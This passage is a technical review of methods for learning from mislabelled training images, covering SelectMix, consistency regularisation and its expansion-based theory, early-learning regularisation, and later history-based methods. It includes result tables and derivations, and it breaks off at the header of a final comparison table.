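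1. Split the training set into several parts, and predict the class of each image with a network trained on the other parts.
2. Flag every image whose predicted class differs from its given label.
3. Train on the unflagged images as they are. Blend each flagged image with a partner, and give the blend a target that is λ parts given label and 1 − λ parts predicted class.

The paper is inconsistent about how the partner is chosen. In its introduction and theory, the partner comes from the predicted class, so a cat labelled "dog" would be blended with another cat. In its method description and pseudocode, the partner comes from the class of the given label, so the cat would be blended with a dog. In that version the proportions are reversed, because the cat makes up λ of the image while "dog" makes up λ of the target.

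The CIFAR-10 comparison includes a useful control that replaces all the given labels with the cross-validated predictions, then applies ordinary mixup. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. Under symmetric noise, the corrupted labels always differed from the true class.

| Method | Symmetric, ρ = 20% | Symmetric, ρ = 40% | Symmetric, ρ = 60% | Symmetric, ρ = 80% | Asymmetric, ρ = 40% |
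|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.27% | 64.94% | 42.22% | 17.54% | 80.49% |
| Mixup | 87.04% | 69.53% | 48.03% | 21.55% | 81.91% |
| Mixup on predicted labels | 91.92% | 89.92% | 83.97% | 38.39% | 90.68% |
| SelectMix | 92.50% | 90.96% | 85.25% | 42.11% | 91.07% |

Most of SelectMix's gain over plain mixup came from replacing labels with predictions. At ρ = 40%, this accounted for 95% of the gain, and choosing what to blend accounted for the rest. The pattern was similar for the human labelling errors in CIFAR-100N, where final accuracy was 50.16% with plain mixup, 59.75% with predicted labels and 62.25% with SelectMix.

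SelectMix relies on cross-validated predictions, which are less reliable when the networks that make them are inaccurate. At ρ = 80%, plain mixup reached 56.89% accuracy at its best epoch, compared with 44.43% for SelectMix, although mixup then lost most of that accuracy.

Plain mixup did much worse here than in the 2017 test, where its final accuracy was 87.3% with half the labels randomised. Blending strength may explain the difference. The 2017 test used α = 32 at that noise rate, while SelectMix worked best with α = 1. If plain mixup also used α = 1 here, a fifth of its blends were more than 90% one image. At moderate strength, mixup seems to delay memorisation more than it prevents it. Mixup added only 1.4 points under asymmetric noise, though ordinary training lost less accuracy there.

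Two other results in the paper call for caution. Its introduction states that mixup lowers accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, citing the 2023 study of over-training. That study did not test wrong labels, and *SelectMix* reports a gain of 4.6 points in its own experiments in this setting. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, *SelectMix* reports a final accuracy of 71.17% for mixup and 99.27% for ordinary training. This gap is uncertain evidence against mixup because the ordinary network had apparently lost almost nothing to memorisation after 200 epochs. In Baygorrea and Gomes's equally long MNIST runs, ordinary training lost 31 points after its best epoch with only 40% of the labels wrong.

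## How far consistency alone protects against wrong labels

Most tests of consistency regularisation on wrong labels change several things at once. In the SELF experiments, for example, the mean teacher also trained at a higher learning rate than the ordinary network. Two pieces of work come closer to isolating consistency: experiments with a loss whose consistency term can be removed, and a proof that a consistent classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

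### Consistency falls as a network memorises

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, trained networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise. They measured consistency as how often a network predicts the same class for a training image and an augmented copy of it, which does not depend on the labels. As the networks fitted the wrong labels, consistency and validation accuracy both fell, and consistency fell most around the mislabelled images. You would expect this if a memorised label covers only a small region around one image, because an augmented copy would often fall outside that region.

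*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that networks trained with cross-entropy had a consistency of 86% when the labels were correct, 59% at ρ = 40% and 47% at ρ = 60%.

Consistency is only correlated with accuracy, and the correlation does not hold across different kinds of noise. Consistency was higher under 40% asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise (72% compared with 59%), but test accuracy was lower (49.5% compared with 55.8%). This can happen because a network can consistently confuse two classes.

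### A loss with a removable consistency term

Englesson and Azizpour built their loss from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities, a and b, by measuring how far each lies from a weighted average of the two:

J(a, b; π) = π · D(a, m) + (1 − π) · D(b, m), with m = πa + (1 − π)b

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and π is a weight between 0 and 1. Each training step augments an image twice, which gives two predictions, p and q. With y as the label, written as a list of probabilities, the loss is

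J(y, (p + q)/2; π) / [−(1 − π) log(1 − π)] + w · J(p, q; ½), with w = −1/log(1 − π)

The first term pulls the average prediction towards the label, and the second is the consistency term. A single setting, π, controls both. The consistency weight w is 9.5 at π = 0.1, 1.4 at π = 0.5 and 0.43 at π = 0.9.

The label term limits the effect of wrong labels even without the consistency term. When π is close to 0, it behaves like cross-entropy, and when π is close to 1, it approaches 1 − p(y), which is at most 1. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, the gradient under cross-entropy had a magnitude of 0.95 for the label "dog" and 0.10 for "cat". With the Jensen–Shannon label term at π = 0.5, the magnitudes are 0.21 and 0.10, so the wrong label has much less influence on training.

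The limit 1 − p(y) also has a proof of robustness. Its sum over all K possible labels is always K − 1, so evenly spread wrong labels add the same amount to the loss whatever the network predicts. However, the network learns slowly with this loss, and the proof doesn't cover consistency because w vanishes in the same limit. Englesson and Azizpour name the lack of a proof for the consistency term as their main limitation.

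### The controlled comparison

They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with each loss and tuned every loss with the same effort on clean validation labels. Symmetric noise drew replacement labels from all 100 classes, so a replacement could equal the true label, though rarely. Asymmetric noise changed a label to the next class in a group of similar ones, such as from bicycle to bus. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs.

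| Loss | Correct labels | Symmetric, ρ = 40% | Symmetric, ρ = 60% | Symmetric, ρ = 80% | Asymmetric, ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.6% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Bootstrapping | 77.7% | 68.5% | 53.8% | 13.8% | 64.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon, no consistency term | 78.0% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 45.1% | 49.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon with consistency term | 79.3% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |

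At ρ = 60%, changing the label term to a bounded loss raised accuracy by 20 points, and adding consistency raised it by another 6. Most of the protection against symmetric noise therefore came from the bounded loss. At ρ = 80%, adding consistency did not improve accuracy.

Under asymmetric noise, the bounded loss did not help, while the version with consistency gained 14 points. Bootstrapping, which has no consistency term, scored one point higher, so consistency is not the only way to get this gain.

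The two Jensen–Shannon rows differ in more than the consistency term, because the full loss also averages two predictions and had different best settings. In a separate test of the averaging on CIFAR-100 at ρ = 40%, validation accuracy was 71.0% with one prediction, 68.7% with two averaged predictions and 74.3% once the consistency term was added. The improvement therefore seems to come from the consistency term rather than the averaging.

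Englesson and Azizpour's training curves show that the loss also reduced the fitting of wrong labels. It did less well against instance-dependent noise. At 35% noise on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 68% to 69%, compared with 62% to 64% for cross-entropy and about 66% for generalised cross-entropy, another bounded loss. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than generalised cross-entropy. Englesson and Azizpour also report good results on WebVision, whose labels come from web searches.

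### How much depends on tuning and augmentation

The best π was 0.9 for 60% symmetric noise and 0.1 for 40% asymmetric noise, so the best consistency weight was 22 times as large for the asymmetric noise. To see how much this choice matters, Englesson and Azizpour also chose a single value for all kinds of noise, π = 0.5, using noisy validation labels at 40% symmetric noise.

Accuracy under 40% asymmetric noise then fell from 63.7% to 52.3%, although the learning rate and weight decay were unchanged. Under 60% symmetric noise, the full loss beat the version without consistency by only 2.4 points. At 80%, the full loss reached 13.0%, compared with 27.8% without consistency.

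Comparing three or more augmented copies of each image strengthens the consistency term, but it reduced accuracy under heavy label noise. The suspected reason is that keeping all predictions near uniform then becomes easier than learning from the few correct labels. Laine and Aila's slow ramp-up of the consistency term guards against the same kind of degenerate solution.

A consistency term also seems to need augmentations that change the image more than shifts and mirroring do. With only those two, validation accuracy under 40% asymmetric noise fell from 62.6% to 44.9%, barely above the 42.9% of generalised cross-entropy.

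### Does consistency act on the right or the wrong labels?

Englesson and Azizpour had corrupted the labels themselves, so they could apply the consistency term to only some of the images. The table shows validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise.

| Images with the full loss | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| Correctly labelled only | 72.6% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
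| Mislabelled only | 71.0% | 74.1% | 68.0% |
| All | 71.3% | 74.7% | 73.8% |

They conclude that mislabelled images benefit more, because the best result for those images (74.1%) is higher than the best for correctly labelled ones (72.9%). That is true only at π = 0.5, and at the other two settings consistency on the correctly labelled images helped more. At π = 0.9, where the network learns slowly from the label term, consistency on those images raised accuracy by 15 points, so consistency helps partly by making the right labels easier to learn.

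### The expansion assumption

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about consistency itself. The result concerns pseudolabels, the labels that an earlier model predicts for unlabelled data. The proof depends only on which inputs have a wrong label, so the source of the errors doesn't matter.

Take an image x and all the inputs that lie within a small distance of some augmented version of it. Call this its surroundings. Two images are neighbours if their surroundings overlap, and the neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains every neighbour of every image in V. Let P(V) be the share of a class that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with P(V) ≤ a has

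P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1}

With c = 6, for example, any set containing 2% of all cat images has neighbours that make up at least 12% of them, so small groups of cats are never isolated from the rest. Stronger augmentation gives each image more neighbours and so increases c, which may explain why Englesson and Azizpour's loss depended on augmentation.

A second assumption is that the classes are well separated, meaning that the true class changes within an image's neighbourhood for only a small share of images, less than μ.

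Both assumptions apply to all possible images, not just the training set. Training images are usually too far apart to be neighbours, but unseen images can form a chain between them. These chains address a gap in the argument for temporal ensembling, whose consistency term never compares two different training images. If a network is also consistent around the unseen images linking two training images, its predictions for those two must agree.

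### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the labels in any class are wrong and that sets up to the size of the mislabelled part expand by a factor of more than 3. Let c be this factor or, if smaller, one divided by the highest share of wrong labels in any class. The theorem is about the classifier that minimises

[(c + 1)/(c − 1)] · (share of labels it contradicts) + [2c/(c − 1)] · (share of images around which its prediction changes)

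Wei and colleagues prove that the error of any such classifier, measured against the true classes, is at most

[2/(c − 1)] · ρ + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ

If 10% of the labels in every class are wrong and c = 6, the bound is 4% plus 2.4μ, so the classifier is more accurate than its labels when μ is small.

The proof works by counting the labels that a classifier contradicts. Suppose a perfectly consistent classifier follows the wrong labels on 3% of a class. The neighbours of these images make up at least 18% of the class, and because the classifier is consistent, it is wrong about them too. At most 10% of the class is mislabelled, so at least 8% consists of neighbours whose correct labels the classifier contradicts. It also contradicts the wrong labels it did not follow, which are another 7% of the class, for a total of 15%. Predicting the true class everywhere would contradict only 10%.

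Following wrong labels on 3% of the class therefore gives a higher loss than ignoring them all. The two losses are equal at 2%, which is 10% divided by c − 1. The same 2% limit applies to mistakes on correctly labelled images, so the two limits add up to the 4% in the bound.

The guarantee weakens quickly as noise increases. With 30% of the labels wrong in every class, c cannot exceed 3.33, and the bound is 25.7% at best. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all the wrong labels in a region agree, so it does not apply at 60% noise, where Englesson and Azizpour found a clear benefit.

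### Scattered and concentrated errors

How well consistency protects against wrong labels depends heavily on where those labels are. Suppose the images form clusters of 1,000. All images in a cluster share a true class and are neighbours of one another, and no image has neighbours in another cluster. A perfectly consistent classifier must then predict a single class for each cluster, and it contradicts the fewest labels by choosing the cluster's most common label.

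| Where the wrong labels are | Right and wrong labels per cluster | Consistent prediction | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in every cluster | 700 right, 300 wrong | True class everywhere | 0% |
| 60% in half the clusters, all naming the same wrong class | 400 right, 600 wrong in those clusters | Wrong class in half the clusters | 50% |

Both datasets have 30% wrong labels. In the first, consistency removes every error. In the second, it raises the error from 30% to 50%, because the 600 wrong labels in each affected cluster all name the same class, and the model predicts that class for the 400 correctly labelled examples too. If the 600 wrong labels were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 67, and the model would predict the correct class for the whole cluster because its 400 labels would be the largest group.

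Separate clusters like these can violate the expansion assumption, since a set that fills a whole cluster has no neighbours outside it. But Wei and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that only requires every set of mislabelled images to be outnumbered by its correctly labelled neighbours of the same class. The scattered errors meet this condition, with 700 correctly labelled neighbours for at most 300 mislabelled images, so the theorem guarantees zero error. It gives no such guarantee for the concentrated errors, where 600 mislabelled images have only 400 correctly labelled neighbours.

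Real networks behave much like the example. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) corrupted 20% of the MNIST labels. A network reached almost 100% accuracy when the errors were scattered randomly over the dataset, but about 80% when whole groups of similar images were given the same wrong label. The network's output for a test image roughly matched the mix of labels among similar training images, so it was wrong where a wrong label was the most common. The experiments used no consistency term, so the result supports the counting argument but doesn't test the regulariser.

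*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that wrong labels can do much more harm when they agree. Networks were trained with mixup on CIFAR-10 after 60% of the labels were changed. Accuracy was 76.0% when the mislabelled images from each class were spread over five other classes, but 12.3% when they were all assigned to the same class. In simulated data, errors concentrated far from the true class boundaries lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

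### Testing the theory on images

Expansion concerns images outside the training set, so Wei and colleagues could not check it on a normal dataset and used an image generator instead. A network that sorted the generated images into ten classes misclassified 6.3% of them. For 20% of the sampled images, a search found a very similar image that the network misclassified, with pixels changed by an average of 2.4% of their range. The misclassified set therefore has a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its size, just above the required factor of 3. However, the assumption covers every subset of the misclassified images, and they measured only the whole set.

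They then labelled 100,000 new images with this network and trained a second network on those labels with virtual adversarial training. The error rate fell to 4.3%. The second network was more likely to correct misclassified images that were close to a correctly classified one, as the theory predicts.

A further experiment separates the effect of consistency from the effect of retraining. A network trained on one dataset labelled the images of another. A second network then learned from those labels, with and without virtual adversarial training. The first network's accuracy is roughly the share of labels that were right. Each result is the best accuracy reached during a single run.

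| First dataset → second dataset | First network | Second network | Second network with virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| MNIST → MNIST on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 (both photographs of objects) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
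| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% |

Consistency helped in every case, by between 0.3 and 19 points. The largest and smallest gains both came with slightly over 40% of the labels wrong, so the noise rate alone does not predict how much consistency helps. The position of the errors may explain the difference, but Wei and colleagues did not measure it.

### What the proof leaves out

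The theorem describes the best classifier under its objective but not how training would find it. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of contradicted labels directly, so real methods use cross-entropy and a smooth penalty. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021), which builds on the same assumption, takes the solution as given and does not analyse the optimisation. The theory therefore leaves out early learning, the ramp-up of w and confirmation bias, which all affect whether a network ends up predicting the true classes or the memorised labels.

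With a finite training set, a flexible enough network could fit every wrong label and still be consistent in a small region around each image, because training images are rarely neighbours. Both parts of the objective would then be zero on the training set. Wei and colleagues exclude such solutions with bounds that require the network's predictions to withstand small disturbances in every layer, relative to the size of its weights and the number of images. Whether a real network meets this requirement depends on its architecture and training.

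The objective also sets the weight of consistency using c, which nobody knows for a real dataset. The proof assumes that errors have enough correctly labelled neighbours, which is hard to check without the true labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the expansion argument to labels from weaker models, which may also leave some examples unlabelled.

### Consistency without any labels

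Labels may matter less if a network has already learned the classes. Wei and colleagues prove that a consistent classifier can recover the true classes without labels if sets of up to half a class expand and the classifier uses every class often enough. It has no way to match those classes to their names, though, so it might label every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) trained a model without labels to answer questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Mirroring the image reverses the correct answer to such a question, so they can reward the model for giving opposite answers to the original and the mirror image without knowing which answer is right. A model that always confused left and right would also earn the full reward. The method therefore relies on the model answering correctly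 more often than not before this training starts.

A model trained on consistency alone was nearly as accurate as one trained on correct answers on four kinds of spatial question (left or right, depth, size and relative distance). The gains carried over from one kind of question to another and between indoor and outdoor scenes. Uscidda and colleagues take this as a sign that the training brings out abilities the model already had.

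## Early-learning regularisation: correcting the gradient of mislabelled examples

In temporal ensembling and mean teacher, the target comes from the network itself, so when the network memorises wrong labels, the target shifts towards them too. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) introduces early-learning regularisation (ELR) to prevent this memorisation. ELR stores the same running averages as temporal ensembling, but its regularisation term uses them to offset the effect of wrong labels on the network's weights and keep the effect of right labels strong.

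### Why averaged targets are not enough

An average of past predictions can still fit wrong labels if it isn't used in training. In an appendix experiment, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, using only cross-entropy. They kept a running average of each image's predictions with β = 0.7, which had no influence on training. The averages eventually fit the wrong labels, and their accuracy dropped.

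Another appendix tests a network that does learn from the averages. Let t(k) be the target's probability for class k. The loss adds a penalty that, for a fixed target, differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a constant:

−log p(y) − w · [t(1) log p(1) + … + t(K) log p(K)]

With a small w, the network memorised the wrong labels as in ordinary training. A larger w delayed memorisation without preventing it. The network first overfitted its early targets, whether right or wrong, and then the wrong labels.

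The gradient shows why. For the score of class k it is

p(k) − y(k) + w · [p(k) − t(k)]

where y(k) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. If the image is mislabelled, y(k) is 0 for the true class, and the gradient vanishes when p(k) is w/(1 + w) times the target. The prediction therefore always settles below the target, and the running average then moves down towards it. Suppose the network reaches this point in every epoch, with β = 0.7 and a target that starts at 90% for the true class. The target falls below 50% after 8 epochs with w = 3 and after 61 epochs with w = 30.

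The penalty also works against correct labels. A running average lags behind a network that is still improving, so the network may give the true class 95% while the target gives it 90%. With w = 3, the penalty then outweighs the cross-entropy and pushes the predicted probability back down.

### Why right labels dominate first

ELR's design comes from a theorem about a much simpler model, a two-class linear classifier. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, where v is a unit vector, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. A share ρ of the labels is redrawn at random from both classes, so half of the redrawn labels are still right.

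At the start of training, the classifier's error is about the same size on every example, so every example has a similar influence on the gradient. Because most labels are right, the combined gradient points largely along v, the direction that separates the true classes. During this phase, the classifier's accuracy in predicting the true labels of the mislabelled examples rises from about 50% to over 99.99%.

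As the classifier improves, mislabelled examples gain influence over the gradient relative to correctly labelled ones, and the gradient begins to point in directions unrelated to v. In a space with many dimensions, there are enough such directions to tell individual examples apart, so the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The number of examples n and the number of dimensions d both grow without limit, with d between (1 − ρ/2)n and n. At ρ = 40%, 10,000 examples would need between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions.
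- σ stays below a constant that depends on ρ but not on n or d.
- Training uses gradient descent on the whole dataset with a small fixed step, starting from random weights of a set length.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* called the setting highly contrived, because a small σ makes the examples in a cluster almost identical. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues replied that the clusters are huge when d is large, since their radius is about σ√d. The meta-reviewer was not convinced and asked for exact conditions on σ.

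The published proof fixes σ independently of d, but its bound for 99.99% accuracy requires a σ of about one millionth or less. At that σ, a cluster's radius exceeds the distance between the two centres only in trillions of dimensions, so the reviewer's description is fair for any realistic dataset. The phenomenon doesn't require such a small σ, however. In a simulation with σ = 0.1, a linear classifier learned the true classes before memorising the wrong labels, although the simulation's 50 examples in 100 dimensions fall outside the theorem's range.

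A later paper, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), analyses a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs each combine a signal that depends on the true class with random noise unique to that example. It proves that by the end of the first stage of training, the network fits every correct label and assigns every mislabelled example to its true class. Later in training, the network uses the noise to memorise a fixed share of the wrong labels.

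If a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, the final test error is at least 10%. This bound is for test inputs that reuse noise from the training examples, so it does not directly apply to new data. The proof also assumes far more dimensions than examples and a particular balance between signal strength and the number of examples.

Liu and Lu's exception, in which networks fitted wrong labels first, was brief on images. In their MNIST run with 20% noise, the network matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and 2.89% of the right ones at the first epoch. At the second, it matched 5.71% of the wrong labels and 48.09% of the right ones. With full batches, an epoch is a single update, so this reversal would hardly affect a method that averages predictions over many epochs.

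### A term that changes the gradient

The theorem suggests two aims for a regulariser: keep the influence of correctly labelled examples high, and neutralise that of mislabelled ones. The ELR loss for one image is

−log p(y) + w · log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here ⟨p, t⟩ = p(1)t(1) + … + p(K)t(K), which is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, so this agreement lowers the loss.

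To find the gradient, hold t fixed and differentiate with respect to the score z(k). The softmax gives the derivative of ⟨p, t⟩ as p(k)[t(k) − ⟨p, t⟩]. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

p(k) − y(k) + w · g(k), with g(k) = p(k) · [⟨p, t⟩ − t(k)] / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

The sign of g(k) depends on whether the target for class k is above or below ⟨p, t⟩, the average of the target's entries weighted by the predicted probabilities. For the class with the largest target entry, g(k) is never positive, so gradient descent keeps raising that class's score even when its predicted probability is already above the target. The Kullback–Leibler penalty would lower the score in that case.

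Take an image of class 1 with the wrong label 2, a prediction p = (0.7, 0.3) and a target t = (0.9, 0.1). The cross-entropy part of the gradient for class 1 is +0.70, which lowers the score of the true class. ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, so

g(1) = 0.7 × (0.66 − 0.9) / 0.34 = −0.49

The total is 0.70 − 0.49w. If w is above about 1.4, the total is negative, and training moves the prediction towards the true class despite the label. With w = 1, training still moves the prediction towards the wrong label, but the gradient is only 30% as large as it would be without the regulariser.

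The table uses w = 3 and adds three other cases. A negative total raises the score of class 1, the true class.

| Given label | Prediction p | Target t | Cross-entropy part | ELR part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1), right | +0.70 | −1.48 | −0.78 |
| Right | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.9, 0.1), right | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| Wrong | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9), wrong | +0.70 | +0.76 | +1.46 |
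| Right | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9), wrong | −0.70 | +1.48 | +0.78 |

In the second row, the network has almost learned the image, and cross-entropy alone would give the image hardly any influence on training. ELR restores that influence, so correctly labelled images keep affecting what the network learns.

The last two rows show what happens when the target is wrong. ELR doubles the push towards the label if the label is also wrong, and overrides the label if it is right. The second case is a risk for the rare but correctly labelled images that Feldman wants a network to memorise, because early in training the network tends to classify them as something more common. ELR cannot distinguish such an image from a mislabelled one. It relies on the early predictions being right more often than the labels they contradict.

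### Whether the target holds

In the simplified calculation for temporal ensembling's squared penalty, the target drifted towards the wrong label however large w was. ELR gives a different result under the same assumptions, which are that the network divides its probability between the true class and the wrong label and reaches the lowest loss in every epoch. With w = 3 and a target of 90% for the true class, the prediction settles at 94%. This is above the target, so the running average rises and the target moves further towards the true class.

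A target that gives the true class a probability above w/(2w − 2) strengthens itself, and one below that drifts towards the wrong label. This threshold is 75% for w = 3 and 58% for w = 7. With w at 2 or less, every target drifts. The calculation leaves out the influence of other images, which must matter in practice, because Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues got their best results under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 with w = 1.

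The target therefore has to put most of its weight on the true class before memorisation starts, but it should not lock in the network's first predictions. ELR uses the running average from temporal ensembling, except that it updates an image's target each time the image appears in a batch and does not correct for the average starting at zero. With β = 0.7, the entries of t add up to only 0.30 after one epoch and 0.83 after five, so the term is weak while predictions are still poor. On CIFAR-100, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues also raised w gradually.

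Averaging was essential. Without it (β = 0), accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise fell to 38%, well below that of ordinary training. The target is then the current prediction, so the term pushes the network to be more certain of the class it already ranks highest. Accuracy varied little among the larger values of β and was only mildly sensitive to w.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

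Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues trained 34-layer networks and compared ELR with other methods that change only the loss. For symmetric noise, they redrew labels from all classes, so a new label could match the true one. The table gives average test accuracy over five draws of the noise. The last column gives results with a learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts. Symmetric cross-entropy, the strongest competitor in most of these settings, adds a second cross-entropy term with the label and prediction swapped.

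| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Symmetric cross-entropy | ELR | ELR, cyclic learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.88% | 87.13% | 89.15% | 91.43% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 53.82% | 68.12% | 73.86% | 80.69% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 80.11% | 82.51% | 90.12% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.20% | 62.27% | 68.28% | 68.43% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 18.10% | 25.91% | 29.78% | 30.27% |
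| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 42.74% | 69.32% | 73.26% | 73.73% |

At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, ELR improved accuracy by 20 points over ordinary training, and the cyclic learning rate added almost 7 more. Ordinary training reached 53.82%, so the network had probably not memorised all its labels, since complete memorisation would leave accuracy near 28%, the share of correct labels.

ELR was especially robust to asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point as the noise rose from 10% to 40%. SELF had reached only 53.83% accuracy with 40% of the labels moved to the next class.

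ELR's weakest result is on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, where generalised cross-entropy, which stores no targets, did almost as well, with 29.16% accuracy. Of the 450 training images in each class, about 94 have the right label and fewer than four have any given wrong one, so pooling the labels of a class's images would still reveal the true label. But the network has to learn from these labels which images belong together, so it makes many early mistakes, which ELR then preserves.

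Training curves for CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise show that the ordinary network went through early learning and then memorised the wrong labels. With ELR, the network kept predicting the true class for most mislabelled images until the end of training.

The best settings depended on the dataset and the type of noise. On CIFAR-10, they were w = 3 and β = 0.7 for symmetric noise, and w = 1 and β = 0.9 for asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, they were w = 7 and β = 0.9. The range of w is much narrower than temporal ensembling's 30 to 3,000, but choosing a value still requires a validation set.

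### What the additions in ELR+ contribute

ELR+ adds three components to ELR. It computes targets with averaged weights, as mean teacher does, trains two networks that supply each other's targets, and blends the training images with mixup at α = 1. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues tested every combination of these components on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| Additions to ELR | 40% noise | 80% noise |
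|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | 72.54% |
| Second network | 91.86% | 73.49% |
| Weight averaging | 92.09% | 76.50% |
| Mixup | 91.05% | 81.43% |
| Second network and weight averaging | 92.95% | 80.13% |
| Second network and mixup | 93.51% | 84.75% |
| Weight averaging and mixup | 93.04% | 87.23% |
| All three (ELR+) | 93.68% | 88.62% |

At 80% noise, the three additions raised accuracy by a total of 16.1 points. How much each contributed depends on the order in which they are added. Averaged over all orders, mixup accounts for 9.5 points, weight averaging for 4.7 and the second network for 1.9. At 40% noise, the total gain was only 2.9 points, split much more evenly among the three.

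Every row includes the ELR term, so the experiment doesn't show how well the additions would do without it. Mixup alone had a best accuracy of 71.6% at 80% noise in the paper's main comparison, about 10 points lower than ELR with mixup, although the training settings may differ.

In that main comparison, ELR+ used an 18-layer network and reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise and 75.2% at 90%. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, it reached 58.2%, nearly twice the accuracy of plain ELR. Many papers on competing methods report the highest test accuracy of any epoch, and by that measure ELR+ reaches 93.3% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. The additions to ELR roughly double the training time, from 1.1 to 2.3 hours on one graphics processor.

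### Keeping a longer record of each image

A single running average can be the same for an image whose prediction has always been uncertain and one whose prediction recently changed. Two methods from 2025 store more of each image's history and use it to determine how much to rely on the label.

Sarfraz, Zonooz and Arani (2025), who introduced CARoL in *Consistency Aware Robust Learning under Noisy Labels*, first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and counted how often its prediction matched each image's given label. The share of matching epochs was high from the start for right labels, but began low for wrong ones and grew as the network memorised them. The network memorised a wrong label earlier if it resembled the true class, such as "dog" for a cat. This could be a problem for ELR too, because its targets have less time to become confident in such cases.

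CARoL trains on this record in several steps:

1. Keep a running average of the network's weights, and update it less and less often as training proceeds, so that early learning has more influence on it.
2. Count how often the averaged network has predicted each class for each image. The share of predictions that match the given label is the image's consistency score.
3. Trust a label if its score exceeds a threshold, which is lower for classes where scores are generally low. Give other labels less weight the further their loss exceeds what is typical for their class.
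4. Train suspect images on the averaged network's confident predictions, and use its predictions as their labels in mixup.
5. Pull all predictions towards those of the averaged network with a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

The last step is the kind of penalty that failed in the ELR appendix, and it didn't prevent memorisation here either. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, ordinary training reached 66.0% accuracy at its best epoch and ended at 28.1%. Adding only the penalty raised the best accuracy to 71.2%, but the final accuracy was still 28.3%. Reweighting the labels ended at 44.8%, and combining the two ended at 52.9%. The full method ended at 93.5%, so at this noise rate most of the gain in final accuracy depends on training on suspect images with predicted labels.

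*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores four averages per image instead of one. The newest average is updated with the current prediction, and each older one is updated with part of the next newer one. In epoch e, the current prediction gets a weight of 4/(e + 1) in the newest average, which is 40% in epoch 9 and 4% in epoch 99. If a prediction switched completely after epoch 100, the old prediction's share of the newest average would take 19 epochs to fall to half, compared with two epochs in ELR with β = 0.7.

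ChronoSelect keeps these records for a weakly and a strongly altered version of each image and sorts the images into three groups. An image counts as clean if the loss on its given label falls steadily from the oldest average to the newest and both versions agree on the predicted class throughout. An image is a boundary case if the loss falls but the versions disagree. All other images count as noisy. The method trains on clean images with cross-entropy and on boundary cases with generalised cross-entropy. For noisy images, it ignores the label and trains two networks to agree.

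However, the loss also falls steadily while a network memorises a wrong label, so the method may treat the mislabelled image as clean and train on it with full cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues prove that the four averages converge if the network's predictions do, but this holds whether those predictions are right or wrong.

The table compares both methods with ELR+ on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
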